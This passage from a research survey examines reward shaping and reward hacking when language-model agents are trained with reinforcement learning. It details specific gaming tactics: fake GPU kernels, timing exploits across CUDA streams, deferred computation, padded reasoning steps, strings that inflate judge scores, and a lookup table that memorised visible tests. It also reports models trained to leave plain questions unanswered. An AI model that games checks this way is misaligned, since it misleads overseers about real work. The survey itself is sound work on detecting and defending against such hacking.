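The theorem also assumes that the evaluator knows how efficiently each kind of effort raises each feature, and that the agent makes the best possible choice. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes part of this by allowing for agents who don't fully understand the scoring rule or how their effort affects the features. A policy early in training is similar, since it can't learn to use a shortcut until it has sampled it.

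### Added rewards that cancel out

Reinforcement learning has its own theory of extra rewards. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) show how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The trainer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this reward to each step:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The table shows a three-step attempt with γ = 0.9 and a final potential of zero.

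| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 7 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | −30 | 0.81 | −24.3 |

The contributions add up to −10, the negative of the starting potential. In symbols, the intermediate potentials cancel:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

All attempts at a task begin in the same state, so they have the same starting potential, Φ₀. If the final potential is zero, the added rewards have the same total whatever the agent does, so they don't change the ranking of policies.

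The potential at the end of an attempt can make a worse outcome score higher than a better one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no real reward and a potential of 1,000. With the added reward, the second ending scores higher for any γ above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops removes this problem. IGPO, the information-gain method from the previous section, never subtracts the model's final confidence, so an agent earns more for being confident at the end.

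If added rewards don't take this form, an agent can gain reward by going in circles. Klassen (2016) illustrates this in slides on the 1999 paper with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. A trainer who wants to speed up learning adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. If the 3 points came from a potential, the bicycle would lose them when it stepped back, and each loop would lose it 2 points overall. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

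Ng and colleagues also prove that an added reward changes the best policy in at least some tasks unless it is potential-based or only rescales the original reward. Other added rewards may still be harmless in a particular task.

### Checking the profile-share reward

The reward that Liu and colleagues use for kernels doesn't have this form. Each correct program earns its profile share, and the rewards from up to three turns are added without a discount. If the model resubmits the same program, it earns the full share again, as the bicycle earns its points on every loop. A reward based on a potential of the code would be zero, because the code hasn't changed. The three-turn limit caps how often the model can repeat this.

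Repetition increases the distortion from the earlier example. If one rollout submits the 7 ms program three times and another submits the 8 ms program three times, their totals are 7.29 and 6.75 without the share, and 7.71 and 9.75 with it. The slower program now leads by about 2, although the speedup term alone would have favoured the faster one. For this reason, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as a property of the combined reward rather than of any one component.

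A trainer could make the bonus potential-based by rewarding changes in the share and subtracting the final share at the end. If the shares after three turns were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, the bonuses would be +0.5, +0.5 and −1.0, whereas the current reward gives 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0. But the new bonuses would add up to zero in every rollout, and because GRPO compares totals, they would have no effect on training.

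It would have little more effect in Liu and colleagues' method, which credits each turn with all the rewards from that turn onwards. The second turn would get −0.5 and the third −1.0, whatever the model did in them, because each sum depends only on the share before that turn. These sums could change the noise in the updates but not their average direction. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give the general rule that potential-based rewards don't change the advantage of any action.

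If the outcome reward already ranks finished programs correctly, a trainer can therefore use a potential-based signal to help the policy learn without changing the goal. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several methods that learn to estimate the value of each action, the added rewards have the same effect as better initial estimates. If the trainer wants the agent to prefer work on the hard part even when the outcome reward doesn't, the signal can't be potential-based. The trainer then has to check whether the agent can raise the signal in easier ways and whether the signal might displace valuable work.

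### Where trained models differ

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is about the best possible policy, which training may never reach. The kernel with the highest speedup reward is not lazy, but a small model may learn to write lazy kernels because its ambitious ones usually fail. A reward that changes the best policy in theory might still help such a model by encouraging it to keep attempting the hard part until it succeeds more often. Kimi K2.5's training takes this approach by rewarding delegation at first and then reducing that reward to zero.

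Models also differ from the workers in the economic theories. A model loses nothing personally by working harder and doesn't need a wage to take part. Training changes its policy through many small updates, whereas the theories assume that a worker chooses the best response to a contract. Wang and Huang argue that these differences don't matter if the model behaves as if it were maximizing something, which researchers can test by checking whether its choices stay consistent as budgets and rewards change.

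Experiments partly support the theory. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against learned reward models that did not check facts. One reward model rewarded confident details, and the models trained on it invented details about nonexistent things, such as studies and companies, in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and the models trained on it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

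The models also tended to agree with wrong answers that a user suggested. Neither reward model penalized this or gave much extra reward for it, and the tendency hardly changed during training. Training therefore moved the models towards the behavior that was rewarded, but did not worsen a fault that was merely left unpenalized. This is milder than Wang and Huang's prediction that agents will withdraw effort from everything the reward omits. Training may still have displaced some effort, since the models rewarded for confident details answered 5 to 6 percentage points fewer plain questions correctly than before.

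## How agents game these signals, and which defences have been tried

An agent can raise a process-attribution reward without doing better work by producing more of whatever the reward counts, putting effort only where the score applies, or corrupting the measurement. Training can also go wrong without any gaming when every attempt at a task fails, because the agent then has only this reward to learn from. A defence against one of these failures often does not prevent the others.

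### Padding the count

Agents rewarded for parallel work could game the reward with useless subagents and longer side threads. Zhang lists similar habits in multi-agent training. Agents make redundant tool calls when a trainer rewards successful ones, and write longer messages when a judge scores them.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, also encourage padding. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), policies often repeat early steps that are known to earn partial credit. Its remedy is to subtract 0.3 from the reward of any solution that loops without reaching the exact answer. The policies in *ScalePRM* (2025) began writing so many steps that the model checking them detected only a few of the errors.

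Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the practice of adding up step scores. Suppose a solution has three planning steps that score +1 each, followed by a faulty calculation that scores −1. If each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, the planning steps get +2, +1 and 0, and the calculation gets −1. Training then makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. In the experiments, models did learn to think about problems without solving them.

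Cheng and colleagues instead give the worst step's score to that step and every step before it. In the example, all four steps get −1. With this rule, training on step scores performed as well as training on checked answers after about 30% as many updates, while adding up the scores made training collapse almost immediately.

Taking the minimum still leaves a reason to stop early, because a plan with no calculation has a minimum of +1, the same as a perfect solution. The gaming that Cheng and colleagues observed included answers with one step or none. Adding 10% verifiable rewards, which come from checking the final answer, to the step scores reduced gaming further and produced their best model.

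### Working only where the score applies

The profile-share reward can lead a model to replace good library code, and deletion-based credit can reward an agent for holding back a fact. In both cases the agent shifts its work to where it earns credit. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in coding agents that write whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that each check one feature, but not the tests that combine those features.

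Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings but often failed many of the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It handled joining, grouping and filtering in separate pieces of code that didn't share information, so it couldn't answer a query that needed all three. The gap between the two pass rates also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

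Only part of this gap comes from gaming. An agent that tries to build a coherent program and fails will also do worse on the hidden tests, and the team found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare.

An earlier study by the same team, which the paper includes as an appendix, comes closer to attribution. Agents optimized 43 GPU kernels for speed in isolation, and the researchers then measured whether the kernels made training a complete model faster. Overall, 73.8% of optimizations improved the isolated speed without improving the full program. The gap between the success rates for isolated kernels and for the full program widened from 26.4 points after 10 steps of search to 57.8 after 100.

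Some edits speed up an isolated kernel by breaking it for real use, for example by disabling the gradients that training needs. A sound kernel can also fail when tested in the full program if it takes up too little of the program's running time to produce a measurable gain. The study counts both as reward hacking.

### Fake kernels

An agent can also earn a reward for code that doesn't do the required work. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues at the company Makora identified six kinds of fake kernel in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026). Their first defence is a static check, which reads the code without running it. The check follows every reference from the program's entry point and requires that at least one custom kernel be reachable.

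KernelGym, the training environment from Liu and colleagues, instead checks execution by recording which Triton kernels start when the program runs. The last two columns of the table are deductions from applying each rule to Makora's examples, not test results.

| Fake kernel | What the program does | Static check | Execution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the original PyTorch operation and nothing else | Rejects | Rejects |
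| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Rejects | Rejects |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Accepts | Rejects |
| Identity kernel | Computes the result in PyTorch, then copies it with a custom kernel | Accepts | Accepts |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones | Accepts | Accepts |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Accepts | Accepts |

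Makora gives programs that pass the static check to GPT-5, which looks for the known tricks and can also flag unfamiliar ones.

One model wrote a kernel that it never called, and its program skipped the real computation in PyTorch's default training mode, which made it look fast. To catch this, KernelGym runs each program in both training and evaluation mode and marks it as incorrect if no Triton kernel runs in either.

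When Liu and colleagues switched the check off for their 8-billion-parameter model, training stalled after about 50 steps. With the check on, the share of hacked kernels from the 14-billion-parameter model fell during training from about 20% to about 3% on Level 2 of KernelBench. That drop may overstate the improvement if the figure counts only the hacks that the check can detect, because a model that switched from forgotten kernels to no-op kernels would also appear to improve.

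No-op kernels could defeat even the profile-share reward. Suppose a program leaves all 10 ms of the original work in PyTorch and adds 6.67 ms of kernels that multiply by one. Its speedup is 0.6 and its profile share is 0.4, so its reward is 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. Without the useless kernels, the reward would also be 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.0. The share rises by as much as the speedup falls, so the padding does not lower the reward, and a share of 0.4 is just enough for the filter to keep the program every time. This is a calculation, not an observed training result.

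### False timings

An agent can make a program appear faster by exploiting how it is timed, without improving the kernel. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write faster CUDA code and found that 82 of its 250 programs exploited a fault in KernelBench's timer. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. The timer tracked only the main stream, so when programs moved work to other streams, it stopped before that work was finished. This produced an apparent average speedup of 18 times. The fix was to wait for every stream to finish before stopping the timer.

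Li and colleagues describe three other tricks:

- Some programs returned an object that held the inputs and did the calculation only when the correctness test read the result, after the timing had ended.
- Some stored earlier results by memory address and returned them when the same address came up again. The answers were usually wrong but occasionally close enough to pass.
- Some reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing a smaller batch.

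To stop the delayed calculation, the team checks that the output is an ordinary array with memory allocated to it. A second model also inspects any program whose reward jumps, using the three most similar known hacks as examples. With the repaired evaluation, the average speedup over PyTorch was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. Li and colleagues say that such tricks can't be anticipated and are discovered only during training. Outside users spotted the delayed calculation.

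### Fooling a trained judge

A policy can exploit a process reward model's errors. In *ScalePRM*, a policy learned to append a different, already solved problem after failing the original one. The reward model judged the whole text and gave it full marks. Because of such gaming, training reward under two of the study's process reward models reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using only scores from process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style. The experiment shows that the score can rise almost to its maximum even when the model can solve very few of the problems. It doesn't show that training destroyed any skill, because a model this small would solve few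 of them anyway.

The policy gamed each judge differently. With a judge called Skywork, it wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. With one from Qwen, it wrote so little that there was nothing to fault. The Qwen judge scores a solution by its worst step, so writing less is a natural way to raise the score.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The best strings, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", raised a small Skywork judge's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The Qwen judge's average score fell under the same attack, yet a policy could still game that judge in training, so resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.

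### When every attempt fails

Suppose a trainer adds a score s, multiplied by a small weight λ, to an outcome reward O. If all the rollouts in a group fail, O is the same for each of them. With s̄ as the mean of the scores and σ as their standard deviation, GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (O + λsᵢ − O − λs̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

When the outcomes are the same, the outcome reward cancels, as expected. But λ cancels too, so making the extra reward smaller doesn't weaken its effect.

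For example, four failed rollouts with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. If the first rollout had succeeded and earned an outcome reward of 1, the advantages with λ = 0.1 would be +1.73, −0.63, −0.58 and −0.53. The extra reward therefore has little effect when one rollout succeeds but fully determines the advantages when all four fail.

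An extra reward can be useful if a higher score brings the agent closer to success, as with a reward for finding the right file. If a higher score leads away from success, the success rate falls and more groups of attempts fail completely. The extra reward then has more influence on training, which lowers the success rate further. With a success rate of 40%, about 13% of groups of four attempts fail completely. At 10%, about 66% do, and the extra reward determines most of the training.

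Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this with agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Success earned 10 points. At each step, the agent also predicted simple features of its next observation, such as its location, and earned 0.1 times the change in its accuracy since the previous step. These rewards total at most 0.1 per attempt. They resemble potential-based shaping, but the theorem doesn't cover them because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions. The same algebra applies to any added score, including one that rewards attribution instead of prediction.

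The 4-billion-parameter model improved at first, peaked at a success rate of 34.4%, and then declined to zero by step 85. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models reached zero by steps 30 and 65. By the end, the agents predicted every observation correctly because they had settled into situations that were easy to predict. They used all 50 allowed steps and completed no tasks. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

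Lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse. Bounding the total didn't help either, because this version of GRPO normalized individual step rewards, up to 200 per group, instead of the totals. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Which variants avoided the collapse

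The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 test games, with one training run per row. The number of games alone gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, dropping groups where every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, normalized separately and capped | 27.9% |
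| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but training with the prediction reward still did no better than the same training without that reward. Dropping the failed groups also prevented the collapse, and the result was close to ordinary training. The capped version avoided complete failure but did worse than using no extra reward.

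Wang also tried fading the reward to zero. With a slow fade, performance began to fall while the reward's weight was still 0.068, and the agent didn't recover after the reward was gone. A faster fade that ended during the early improvement left the agent at 40.1% on a smaller validation set, compared with 49.5% for training without the reward. Switching off the division after a collapse didn't help either, presumably because an agent that never succeeds gives training no successful attempts to reinforce.

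In another control, the reward was random noise that the agent couldn't influence. Success on the validation set dropped to 23.4%, but the agent didn't get stuck at zero. Amplifying an irrelevant signal is harmful by itself, and the harm appears to be much greater when the agent can control the signal.

A trainer can add a separate objective that teaches the model to write correct predictions, instead of rewarding it for them. This raised the average success rate over three runs to 59.5%. But training on random words instead gave 87.1% in a single run, so the gain apparently didn't come from learning to predict. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with correct predictions collapsed.

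Wang used earlier failures to devise a rule that raises an alarm when the policy's choices have become less random, prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and attempts last at least 95% of the permitted length. The rule detected three further collapses 13, 53 and 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. For an attribution reward, the equivalent warning would be an extra score near its maximum while the agent still fails the task.

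Most of the variants had only one run, and all the main comparisons used models from the Qwen3 family. But the central result recurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the prediction reward lowered success from 60.4% to 1.0% and removing the division by the group's standard deviation restored it to 59.4%. Three other training algorithms without that division also avoided the collapse. *Dr. Kernel* has two protections against it, because its advantages don't use the division and incorrect programs get no reward.

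### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness gate | Extra reward for failed attempts | Useless work in correct programs, and groups where every attempt succeeds | Liu and colleagues use one but didn't test training without it |
| Cap | One huge reward, such as from a timing error | Many small gains, and amplification by normalization | Wang's capped reward avoided collapse but did worse than no reward |
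| Fading to zero | Gaming that appears late in training | Harm done before the reward is gone | Early fading survived and late fading failed, in Wang's runs |
| Filtering samples | Learning from the samples it removes | Anything that passes the filter | Wang's filter prevented collapse; Liu and colleagues didn't test theirs without the share reward |
| Execution check | Kernels that never run | Kernels that run but do nothing useful | Training stalled without it, according to Liu and colleagues |
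| Measurement kept for audit | Nothing directly, but it can reveal gaming | Gaming that raises both measurements | Zhao and colleagues found large gaps, though this isn't an ablation |

A correctness gate stops the extra reward from determining the advantages when all attempts fail, but the agent then learns nothing from its hardest tasks. When every attempt in a group is correct, as in the ThreadWeaver example, the gate has no effect, and small differences in the extra reward can still determine the advantages. A graded outcome such as speedup reduces this risk because successful programs still differ in score. Zhang mentions two systems that similarly make the reward for a tool call depend on the result of the task.

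Whether a cap applies before or after normalization matters more than its size. Wang limited the prediction reward to a hundredth of the reward for success, but normalization made that limit irrelevant. Li and colleagues apply their cap after normalization, at 1.5 standard deviations. If one program in a group of eight has a false speedup of 18 and the others have a speedup of 1, its normalized reward is 2.65. The cap reduces this to 1.5, so training still reinforces the false result, but less strongly.

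Kimi K2.5's rewards for parallel work fade to zero, but Zhang notes that Moonshot AI hasn't published the schedule. A trainer would need to know when the reward has stopped helping, and in Wang's experiments the safe period was obvious only afterwards. A warning rule could help trainers decide when to reduce the reward, although Wang didn't test it for that purpose.

Filtering samples by a measurement puts less direct pressure on that measurement than using it as a reward. The filter in *Dr. Kernel* treats all programs with a profile share above 0.4 alike, so it does not favour a share of 0.9 over one of 0.5. A reward based on the share always favours the higher one. But filtering discards data, and Wang's filter removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step.

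Execution checks have the clearest practical case because every other reward depends on the work being real. Their weakness is that developers write them after seeing a trick. Adding more tests doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined features, the gap for a database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a C compiler grew by 25.

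Asking the agent to look for gaming in its own work also gave mixed results. In the earlier study, having agents review their history after each apparent improvement reduced gaming on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%, but increased it on a set of algorithm design problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Why a training signal becomes weaker evidence

How confidently an overseer can infer good work from a high score depends on how often bad work also gets one, and training can change this. Suppose half of a model's programs are useful, and that 90% of the useful ones but only 10% of the useless ones have a high profile share. A program with a high share then has a 90% chance of being useful. If training on the share teaches the model to pad useless programs until 60% of them have a high share, that chance falls to 60%, even though the average score has gone up.

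Training may also produce more useful programs, which would push the probability back up. But both changes raise the score, so the overseer can't use it to tell which has occurred. Testing the signal in advance doesn't solve this problem either. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that developers usually test these models on whether they can find errors or rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Such tests don't show how a fixed reward model will judge solutions that have been optimized to raise its score.

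Selection can favour gaming even without training. In one *SpecBench* run, an agent wrote a 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that recognized the visible test programs and printed their stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it for its higher visible score.

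A trainer can keep one measurement out of the reward and use it only for audit. For example, a trainer who rewards an agent for profile share could audit how much faster the complete application runs. The audit loses some of its value if developers repeatedly discard models that fail it and keep those that pass, because this also selects for passing the audit, though much more weakly than thousands of training updates would.

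The audit also has to cover something the training signal misses. Under human supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote a C compiler that passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the compiler passed 97.8% of their visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so a second suite of the same kind would also have missed the fault.
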